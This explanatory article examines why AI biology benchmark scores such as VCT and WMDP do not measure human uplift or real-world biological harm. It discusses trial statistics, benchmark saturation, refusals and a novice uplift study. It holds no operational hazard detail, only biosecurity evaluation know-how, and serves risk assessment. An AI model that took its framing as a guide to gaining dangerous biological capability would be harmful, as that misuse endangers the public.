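# Why AI Biology Benchmark Scores Are Not Estimates of Real-World Harm

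## Benchmark score, human gain and harm: three different quantities

AI biology benchmarks are fixed sets of questions about biology and laboratory work, used to test AI models. Some questions test factual knowledge, and others test whether the model can work out why an experiment went wrong. In early 2025, large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to outscore human specialists on many of these tests. Much of the worry about AI and biological weapons is based on these results. The reasoning is that if a model answers questions better than a virologist, an untrained person using it can do much of what a virologist can do.

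Two findings from 2025 suggest that a high benchmark score may not translate into human gain. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That summer, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with leading AI models and the rest with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group, a gap that chance could easily produce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the two findings and notes that the second surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial.

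The findings are compatible because the virology test measured what a model can answer, the trial measured what people can do with access to one, and neither measured harm.

### The three quantities

Take the benchmark score first. Suppose a test has n items, and let cᵢ be 1 if the model gets item i right and 0 if it does not. The score is the mean:

S = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

A model with S = 0.7 got 70% of those items right. Usually a program feeds in the questions and marks the answers, and no one is using the model to carry out a task.

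Uplift is about people. Let Y be how well a person does at some task: 1 for finishing it and 0 for not, say, or a mark out of 100. Write Y(1) for the result this person would get with access to the model, and Y(0) for the result the same person would get without it. Uplift is the average of the difference over some population, where E stands for "the average of":

U = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

As Paskov, Wei and colleagues explain in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the notation belongs to the potential outcomes framework, the theory on which randomised trials rest. It is not specific to AI. If a drug replaced the model, U would be the drug's average treatment effect.

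The formula doesn't specify which people, which task, what time, or what "without" means. A person without the model might have a search engine, a human expert to ask, or last year's model. Each of these baselines gives a different U. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, and they describe an uplift result as the effect of a specific model for a specific population on a specific task at one point in time. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a framework from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) define uplift as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability over what public tools alone allow. They want researchers to fix the population, the baseline, the scenario's scope, the scoring and the decision rule before anyone calls an effect material.

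Other sources use "uplift" loosely. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, concluded that the concept is not well defined and is therefore hard to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects the competing meanings. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute uses the term in relation to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines* avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word presupposes that AI helps. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to the definition above, which allows U to be zero or negative.

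The third quantity is expected harm, E[H], where H is the damage done by deliberate misuse of biology over some period, measured for instance in deaths. E[H] is the average of H over possible futures, weighted by their probability. A model's contribution is E[H] with the model minus E[H] without it, which depends on how many people attempt such misuse, how far they get and what stops them.

The three quantities have different units. The benchmark score S is a share of questions answered correctly, the human gain U might be a change in people's success rate in percentage points, and the expected harm E[H] is a number of casualties. Converting one into another requires assumptions about users and the world that the test does not supply.

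### Why a trial can measure uplift and a benchmark cannot

Nobody can observe Y(1) − Y(0) for a single person. A novice who has spent eight weeks learning with a model cannot go back and spend the same eight weeks, just as inexperienced, without it. Researchers therefore have to compare groups, and the difficulty lies in finding groups that are alike. Suppose they compared people who had chosen to use AI with people who had not. The gap between the two averages would have two parts:

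observed gap = effect of AI on those who chose it + gap that would have existed anyway

If keen and technically able people take up AI sooner, the last term is large and the comparison makes the model look more helpful than it is. A randomised controlled trial assigns access to the model at random, which removes that term apart from chance differences between the groups. The group without AI then shows how the AI group would have done without it, so the difference between the group averages estimates U.

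A benchmark measures neither Y(1) nor Y(0), because it has no user whose performance could change and no condition "without AI". Comparing the model with human experts does not provide either value. When o3 beat most virologists, two kinds of test-taker answered the same questions, whereas uplift is the difference in performance between the same kind of person with and without AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks.

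Even in a randomised trial, the treatment has to stay the same throughout and the comparison group has to go without it. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had trouble with both. Developers update models mid-study, sometimes without notice. One expert expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. Another problem is that some participants given the model hardly use it. If half the AI group use the model and gain 20 points each, while the other half ignore it and gain nothing, then *offering* access adds 10 points on average and *using* it adds 20. Trialists call the first figure the intention-to-treat effect and the second the complier average causal effect. The first is probably more relevant to a company giving a tool to its whole staff, while the second may be more relevant to a determined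 individual.

Two practices from medicine help reduce bias in a trial. In pre-registration, researchers publicly record which outcome they will measure and how they will analyse it before they collect data, so they cannot later pick whichever outcome looks best. Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which group. Participants know when they are talking to a chatbot, so their expectations about AI may affect how hard they try, but researchers can hide the groups from the graders, as Hong and colleagues did.

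### Differences and ratios

When the outcome is success or failure, trials report the effect in one of three ways. Let p₁ be the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without. The absolute difference is p₁ − p₀. The risk ratio is p₁ / p₀, where "risk" is the medical word for probability, here the probability of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without, or [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]. Here are three invented tasks.

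| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hard | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Easy | 60% | 90% | 30 points | 1.5 | 6.0 |

By the risk ratio, AI helps most on the very hard task. By the absolute difference it helps least there: among 1,000 people who try, three more succeed, compared with 300 more on the easy task. "AI quadruples success" and "AI adds three successes per thousand attempts" describe the same row. Neither is dishonest, but a reader who gets only the first will probably imagine something much bigger. (Three in a thousand may still be a great deal if each success is a catastrophe and many people try.)

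People often misread the odds ratio as a risk ratio. On the easy task the odds ratio is 6, but people did not become six times as likely to succeed. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug that raises survival from 70% to 85%, where the odds ratio is 2.4 and the risk ratio is 1.2. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is uncommon (below about 10%), as in the top row. Even specialists often confuse them. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, 26% of which made this mistake.

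Ratios tend to change less than absolute differences when the starting rate changes, so they apply better across populations, according to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a medical reporting guideline. It is sensible to give both figures. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask for both whenever the outcome is yes or no in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the main reporting standard for randomised trials. Only 8% to 20% of trials comply, according to the reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*.

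Each of these figures is estimated from a limited number of people, so it needs a range around it. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. George and colleagues give the example of Australian naval recruits, 20.3% of whom had some adverse effect when they wore prefabricated foot supports, against 12.4% of those who did not. The risk ratio was 1.63, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.76. The result is not statistically significant because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. But the interval also includes 2.7, which would mean 2.7 times the risk. "No significant difference" is therefore a weaker claim than "no difference", and how much weaker depends on the width of the interval.

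Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of participants and on how often they succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effects in the table, a trial would need roughly 30 people per group for the easy task, 200 for the hard one and 4,300 for the very hard one. This is a problem for biosecurity because almost everybody fails at the projects of most concern. The 2025 laboratory trial had this problem because far fewer novices finished than its designers had assumed.

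### The same score, different uplift

Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly on a biology test. Researchers then run a trial of each model in which novices explain in writing why a harmless classroom experiment failed. Graders pass or fail each explanation. With a search engine alone, 20% of novices pass.

The novices who get model A happen to use chatbots every day. They question its answers and ask it to check its reasoning, and 50% of them pass, an uplift of 30 percentage points. The novices who get model B have barely used a chatbot. They type one short question and accept the first reply, and 30% of them pass, an uplift of 10 points. This difference may come entirely from the users rather than from a gap in capability that the benchmark missed, and swapping the groups might have swapped the results. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little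 uplift for someone new to AI tools, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, lists other factors that can change the result, including whether participants may use more than one model and whether safeguards block their questions.

If model A and its practised users stay the same, but the comparison group gets a free AI model from the year before, 45% of that group pass. The uplift from model A drops from 30 points to 5, although its users do no worse. Both figures are correct. The 30 points are what AI adds to a search engine, and the 5 points are what releasing model A adds to the AI that people already have. The error is to mistake one for the other, and it can build up over time. If three successive models each add 10 points to the one before, each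 trial shows only a modest uplift, while the pass rate climbs from 20% to 50%. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

The task matters as much. If the same practised users had to carry out a repaired version of the experiment at the bench instead of writing about it, perhaps 10% would succeed with a search engine and 12% with model A, while the model's score would still be 70 out of 100.

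### From score to harm, premise by premise

Someone who reads a high score as a sign of danger is relying on an argument with several steps. Set out in full, it has five premises:

1. The test samples the skill that a harmful project would need.
2. People who use the model can draw that skill out of it.
3. What they draw out improves what they do.
4. The improvement carries through a whole project, from the first step to the last.
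5. Someone attempts harm with this help, and succeeds.

The argument needs all five to be true. If a reader gives each one an 80% chance of being true, provided the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

A gap in the argument does not make a model safe, however. Harm could come by another route, such as through trained scientists instead of novices, or through a kind of project that no one has tested. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues made this point about trials, saying that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule it out on pathways that nobody studied. Low scores used to be stronger evidence of low risk than high scores now are of high risk. As METR observes, companies could until recently argue that risk was low because models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, since users cannot get from a model what it does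 not have. Models now outperform the experts on most of those tests, so companies can no longer rely on that argument, but the other four premises still need their own evidence.

Developers sometimes acknowledge the limits of the first premise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the virology test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. On the second premise, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some of the model's skill evidently does not reach the user. The third premise can fail even when the user gets a perfect answer, because a search engine might have given the same answer or because the user lacks the hands-on skill to act on it.

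A gain on single steps can grow or almost vanish over a whole project, depending on which step is hardest and whether AI helps with it. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a novice gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If AI raises the success rate at every step to 60%, the chance becomes about 6 in 1,000. That is six times higher, but about 994 of 1,000 novices still fail. Now suppose that one of the ten steps is manual work at which only 1 novice in 100 succeeds, and that AI doesn't help with it. Then no more than 1% of novices will finish, however good the advice on the other nine steps.

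Trials can at least partly test the second, third and fourth premises, using harmless stand-ins for the real task, but no trial can test the fifth. Gupta and colleagues, who had experts estimate how likely written attack plans were to succeed, acknowledge that these estimates are projections, because the plans were not and should not be carried out.

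## What a biology benchmark score measures

The first of the five premises is that the test samples the skill a harmful project would need. Readers can examine this premise without running a trial, by looking at how researchers write the questions, put them to a model and mark the answers. The researchers' choices at each stage can change the same model's score by several points, sometimes by dozens.

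### How researchers make a score

For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had academics and technical consultants think through how someone might misuse a model, then write questions that such a person would run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000.

Then comes the format. The simplest is single choice, where the model picks one of four options. It is cheap to mark, but it rewards guessing. If a test-taker knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, the expected score is:

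S = k + (1 − k) / 4

On multiple-choice questions with four options, someone who knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 60%. Select-all-that-apply questions require picking every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. For open answers, a person or another model grades the response using a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain or avoid. In an agentic task, the model must use software tools to produce something that works, such as a program, and usually another program checks the result.

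Question format affects a model's score even when the subject matter is the same. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out that models score lower on the select-all version of one virology test than on either the single-choice or the written version. A company could therefore raise its reported score by switching from select-all to single-choice questions.

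Finally, the people who run the test choose the prompt, the tools and how long the model may reason, and they decide how to count a refusal. Most average over several runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

### Three question-and-answer tests

Ho and Berg found that three tests appear most often in AI companies' safety reports. The oldest is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of them on biology and the rest on chemistry and cybersecurity. A program marks the answers against a key. Li and colleagues built WMDP to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to check whether "unlearning" methods can remove it.

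Li and colleagues removed sensitive material from WMDP because they meant to publish the questions. They asked instead about knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Some of the biology questions cover material that an unskilled person could mostly find through routine online searches. A model can therefore do well on WMDP without offering much that a search engine lacks. Li and colleagues themselves say that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working procedure.

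AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP and human experts scored 60%. Correcting for guessing with the formula above gives roughly 83% and 47%. The gap is large, but WMDP tests what Ho and Berg liken to science-quiz knowledge.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, instead uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would make a useful research assistant, for instance in reading figures, handling DNA sequences or finding mistakes in a protocol (the written instructions for an experiment). AI companies usually report only some of its parts. For the protocol part, the question writers inserted errors into published protocols and asked the model to spot them. Ho and Berg doubt that invented errors resemble real ones. They also observe that a person with bad intentions could look up the correct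 protocol, so it is unclear what can be learned about misuse from the questions. OpenAI uses its own version of the protocol part, in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety in 2025, is the benchmark most relevant to concerns about biological weapons. It has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, many of them with images, and the question writers aimed for problems whose answers are not on the internet. Many questions rely on tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up by doing or watching. SecureBio recommends a select-all format that gives no credit for a partly correct selection. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind used a single-choice version for Gemini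 2.5 Pro, so that model's score is not directly comparable with a select-all score.

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% in 2025. AI Frontiers argues that these results answer the objection that models know only theory, and Ho and Berg agree that the VCT is more informative about real-world risk than the other two tests. They are right about the comparison. But a question can only test tacit knowledge that someone has managed to put into words or a picture, which excludes skills such as knowing by feel how to handle a sample.

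### What "outperforms 94% of virologists" compares

In the best-known VCT result, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the announcement of the test, explains that each virologist answered questions in their own specialty, and that o3's accuracy on those questions was compared with the virologist's. o3 got more than half of the test wrong, so the 94% should not be read as its accuracy. The figure also doesn't show how large o3's lead was, since a model that beat every expert by a single question would outperform 100% of them.

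The experts could use the internet, but the announcement gives no time limit, which matters because a person who has to search for an answer needs longer than a model that already has it. In their own laboratories, virologists can also repeat an experiment or ask the colleague who ran it, so an average of 22.1% doesn't mean that they fail at four out of five problems there. Ho and Berg add that some questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on. For those questions, an answer marked wrong may reflect a disagreement with the question's writer.

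Scores have risen since. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken it, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. Two months later GPT-5.6 Sol set records on three of four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Once a model has beaten every expert, a comparison with experts cannot show further progress, even though a model that scores 52.0% still has nearly half of the test left to solve.

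These percentiles are less precise than they look, because experts often answer only a few questions each. On another SecureBio test, which covers very rare knowledge, the only expert who beat GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions in their field. The margins of error can also mislead. SecureBio gives the 52.0% a margin of ±0.3 points, which is so narrow that it can only describe how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of all the troubleshooting problems a virologist might meet, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or about 2.8 points. Even this figure assumes that the sample is random, which it isn't, because the experts who wrote the questions set out to make them hard.

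### Saturation and undisclosed methods

A test is saturated when strong models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Saturation is different from beating the experts, and AI companies have confused the two. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic described the VCT as saturated because a model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. For the VCT to be saturated at that score, more than half of its questions would have to be faulty.

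By June 2025, when Ho and Berg reviewed the biology evaluations of eight AI companies, WMDP, LAB-Bench and most of the other public multiple-choice tests they looked at were largely saturated. In early 2023, models had mostly scored below experts on these tests. Within about two years, models were scoring well above experts and close to full marks. Saturation makes risk harder to estimate because a model that has just reached the top of the test and one that is far beyond it can both score 95%.

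Public benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The companies disclosed too little about the rest for Ho and Berg to say much about them. In one case, Anthropic set a threshold for worrying uplift at five times the performance of people with only the internet, who had scored 25%. That implies a threshold of 125%, on a scale that Anthropic's report did not define. It is reasonable to keep dangerous details secret, but Ho and Berg point out that disclosing a marking scale poses little danger. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biology evaluation results.

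*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* used the STREAM reporting standard to measure disclosure more systematically. Even for its best-documented test, the Gemini 2.5 Pro report fully or partly met only 5 of 19 criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report.

Ho and Berg also asked how well the evaluations addressed doubts that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. The evaluations largely did not address two arguments. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skill, which text-based evaluations cannot test. The other is that it needs equipment and premises that are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg found neither argument decisive, because not all tacit knowledge is physical and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations made it plausible that AI enables amateurs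 to build such weapons but gave no strong evidence that it does, and that Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards as a precaution.

### Tests closer to laboratory work

Some benchmarks now replace questions with tasks that look more like laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models software tools and three tasks. The first was a standard DNA design problem. The second was to write code for a laboratory robot to mix liquids and join pieces of DNA. The third, which has no published solution, was a dual-use task (one with both legitimate and harmful applications) related to the screening of DNA orders.

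For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or similar experience, each with at least two years of Python programming. They paid the biologists $200 per task, allowed up to five hours for each and forbade AI help. The biologists spent 175 hours in all. Scores run from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and the models' scores exclude refused attempts.

| ABC-Bench task | Experts' average | Lowest model | Highest model |
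|---|---|---|---|
| DNA design | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Dual-use screening task | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Code for the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.00 |

Every model that gave enough answers to be scored beat the median expert. The table somewhat overstates the models' advantage, though. Many biologists would have used a dedicated design tool or worked by hand, but the test required them to write code, and several lost marks through programming errors. Liu and colleagues suspect that early feedback would have raised the experts' scores too. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the screening task may be the most relevant to biosecurity, because it depends less on coding and more on biological creativity. The experts also came closest to the models on this task.

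Liu and colleagues then tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A person showed OpenAI's o4-mini-high the robot's layout through a webcam, told it where the materials were, ran its code and passed back any error messages. Once the code ran without errors, nobody changed it. Sequencing confirmed that the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. This is good evidence that the code could work in practice, although three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%.

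The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because it often failed to check its work in the simulator, whereas the person in the laboratory kept sending errors back until none were left. A chemistry test from November 2026 found the reverse. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes how researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories, where the models ran 4,079 real experiments. When the task was to find a mixture with a given property, GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. The results probably differ because the DNA robot had to follow a well-documented procedure, while the chemistry models had to search for an answer using noisy measurements, usually with only 12 tries. When the equipment drifted out of adjustment without warning, the model that had been best at this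 search failed to recover in any of its three runs.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that published figures tend to show experiments that worked, so a test built from them may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. To address this, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench in November 2026, a set of 100 tasks on raw data such as photographs of culture plates and instrument readings. Many of the tasks ask whether the evidence is good enough to support a conclusion. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available marks and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to count the bacterial colonies on a plate. It missed some colonies and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high. A trained student would be unlikely to count empty spots. OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Astra's higher score does not show that it can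 make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 43.8% is the same as o3's score on the VCT the year before. The two tests have different questions and marking, so the matching scores don't show whether the models are equally able. Putting the models on one scale would require a statistical model such as item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

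After reading data, a scientist has to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records, gave AI agents the information available at the time and compared their choices with what the laboratory did. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. Together, the five agents met 47% of the criteria that asked them to identify what something was, but only 21% of those that asked them to choose or rank. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The marking treats the laboratory's decision as correct, though another good scientist might disagree with it. Gamow Labs, the company that made the test, also sells tasks of this kind and has an interest in showing that models need them. Still, these results suggest that a test of interpretation alone would overstate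 how well a model can direct a project.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-5 directed a small project. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio asked the model to improve a routine, harmless method for copying DNA in bacteria. Over five rounds, the model proposed 44 variations on the first stage, scientists carried them out, and the next prompt included the best results. The model also suggested 13 changes to the second stage. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

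Unlike a question-and-answer test, this experiment can rule out that GPT-5 copied the whole answer from its training data, because some of its ideas were new and physical results determined whether they worked. However, the scientists measured each variation only once in the screening rounds. Picking the best of 44 single measurements will select some lucky ones, and many of the effects shrank when the scientists retested the top eight. The 79-fold figure avoids this problem because it comes from repeated experiments on the final version. It still isn't a measure of uplift, because the comparison was with the standard method and not with scientists who had the same number of tries without GPT-5.

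People also did all the handling in the main study. In a side test, a robot carried out one of the improved versions and achieved nearly the same relative gain as the human scientists, but its colony counts were about ten times lower. OpenAI mentions the nuances of manual handling among the things still to improve.

Biology benchmarks sample some parts of practical work much better than others. They cover factual knowledge thoroughly and well-documented computer work fairly well. They have begun to cover reading raw data and choosing experiments, where models make more mistakes. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), a set of 750 tasks from OpenAI and Tacit Labs, still describes the vast majority of biology benchmarks as too narrow to capture research-level work.

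Biology benchmarks barely test manual technique or the ability to notice that something has gone wrong and know which details to report. Cai (2025) explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that a VCT question gives the model a scenario with the necessary information and covers only a single exchange. A beginner at the bench may not recognise the problem, and may leave out the detail needed to solve it.

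Newer evaluations are meant to cover longer stretches of work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes, with no human guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, so it did not test whether someone could get access to one. OpenAI said that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

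### Leaked answers, prompts and refusals

A test can ask the right questions and still produce a misleading score if the model saw the answers in training. Suppose a model would get 60% on questions it has never seen, but had memorised the answers to a fifth of the test from its training data. It would score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. The extra 8 points would look like real ability, because a memorised answer earns the same mark as one the model has worked out. The WMDP test is at particular risk because anyone can download its questions. Test designers can reduce this risk by using unpublished material. For its Bio-Probe test, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, and asked GPT-6.2 to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The answers are very unlikely to have leaked, but 21 results are too few for a precise score.

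Prompts can raise a score. Reilly and colleagues picked five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra towards evidence it already had, without giving the answer. One of these hints was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." The model then got all five decisions right, and its score on the task with that hint rose from 20% to 75%. On another task the score rose only from 35% to 40%, even though the main decision changed. Each hinted task ran only once, so chance may explain part of the improvement.

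Reilly and colleagues conclude that the model already contained the knowledge. If so, the original scores understated its abilities. But the people who wrote the hints knew the right answers. A novice who doesn't know where the answer lies cannot write such a hint, while an experienced scientist might do so without thinking. The score without hints may therefore be a fair guide to what a beginner would get from the model but understate what an expert would get.

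A benchmark score depends on how the evaluator counts refusals. If a model refuses 35% of the questions and answers 65% of the rest correctly, it scores 65% when refusals are left out and 42% when they count as wrong. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on one SecureBio test on human pathogens. Counting refusals as wrong better reflects what an ordinary user would receive, while leaving them out better reflects what the model knows. SecureBio reports ABC-Bench results both ways.

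Leaving refusals out can also distort a score, because models do not refuse at random. Counting only the questions it answered, Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's molecular biology test. But it refused more than half the questions, and the ones it answered may have been easier or harder than the rest. On ABC-Bench's screening task, three of the eight models refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%, so the table's range for that task covers only four models.

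For SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks hazardous biology questions, and the model did not refuse any VCT questions. Its score of 52.0% therefore measures the model without that filter, not the product OpenAI's customers use.

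## What happens when people answer the same questions with AI help

The second premise in the argument from score to harm is that people can draw out a model's skill. A direct way to test this is to give people biology benchmark questions and let some of them use AI. Zhang and colleagues, a team from the AI data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, published such a study in February 2026, comparing novices using the internet, novices using AI, experts, and models with no human user.

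### How the study worked

The study used eight benchmarks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, SecureBio's tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. The longest was Long-Form Virology, a six-part design problem.

Ten participants had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and sociology. They took the question-and-answer tests over two months, switching between working with and without AI from task to task. Each person therefore served as their own comparison, and an unusually able participant raised the averages both with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and knew some Python, took the coding tasks and Long-Form Virology. Each of them usually did one task and was randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

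Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it. Those with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Claude, and compare the replies. Those without AI could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

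Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. After a statistical adjustment for variability, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an absolute gain of about 12 percentage points. Dividing the rounded figures gives a ratio of 3.4. A more exact figure comes from converting the odds ratio (OR) at a starting accuracy p₀ of 5%:

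risk ratio = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) = 4.16 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 4.16) ≈ 3.6

The same conversion gives a confidence interval of about 2.4 to 5.3. The correction is small because the internet group rarely answered correctly.

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the laboratory trial, nevertheless repeats the larger figure, describing the novices with AI as "roughly 4x more accurate". A reader who sees only that phrase might not realize that more than 80% of these novices' answers were wrong.

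### Four kinds of test-taker

The comparison is most complete for the VCT and the human pathogen test. The VCT score for a model alone is o3's, as reported in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The other figures come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Test-taker | VCT | Human pathogen test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 41.3% |
| Experts without AI | 22.2% | 31.0% |
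| Models alone | 43.8% (o3) | 41.1% (average of models) |

On the VCT, access to AI added 22.6 points to the novices' score and multiplied it by 5.4. The question format accounts for much of that multiple, because the internet group scored only a little above the 3% or so that guessing earns on select-all questions with five statements. Suppose AI raised the share of questions that novices understood from 2% to 25%, and they guessed on the rest. Their select-all score would rise from 5% to 27%, much as it did in the study. On questions with four options and one right answer, the same gain in understanding would raise their score from 27% to 44%, or 1.7 times the starting score. Format alone doesn't explain the gain, though, because the AI group was still ahead at every half-hour check when Zhang and colleagues gave credit for partly correct selections.

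Novices with AI beat the expert average on three of the four benchmarks that had one. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%. The novices had an advantage in time, with up to 90 minutes per question against the experts' 15 to 30. Their lead on the VCT is also within the margin of error. With two participants per question on 60 questions, each condition had roughly 60 answers, so the 27.7% scored by novices with AI has a margin of about 11 points either way. That score is clearly above the 5.1% for novices without AI, but it can't be distinguished from the experts' 22.2%.

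No experts used AI in this study. It therefore cannot show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or lifts both.

### Why models often did better without the novice

Most novices with AI help scored lower than the models did alone, although they could in principle have roughly matched the model's score by pasting each question into a chatbot and copying out the reply. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Neither group of novices scored anything on ABC-Bench's dual-use screening task, although all four models that Liu and colleagues could score on it had scored above the experts' average.

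A rough calculation gives the size of the loss on the VCT. If the novices' models could answer 44% of the questions, as o3 did, and the novices did no better than the internet group on the other 56%, those other questions would contribute about 3 points to the novices' 27.7%. The remaining 25 points would come from the questions a model could answer, so novices answered only about 57% of those correctly. The real share may differ, since some participants used weaker models than o3 and the 60 questions were only part of the full test.

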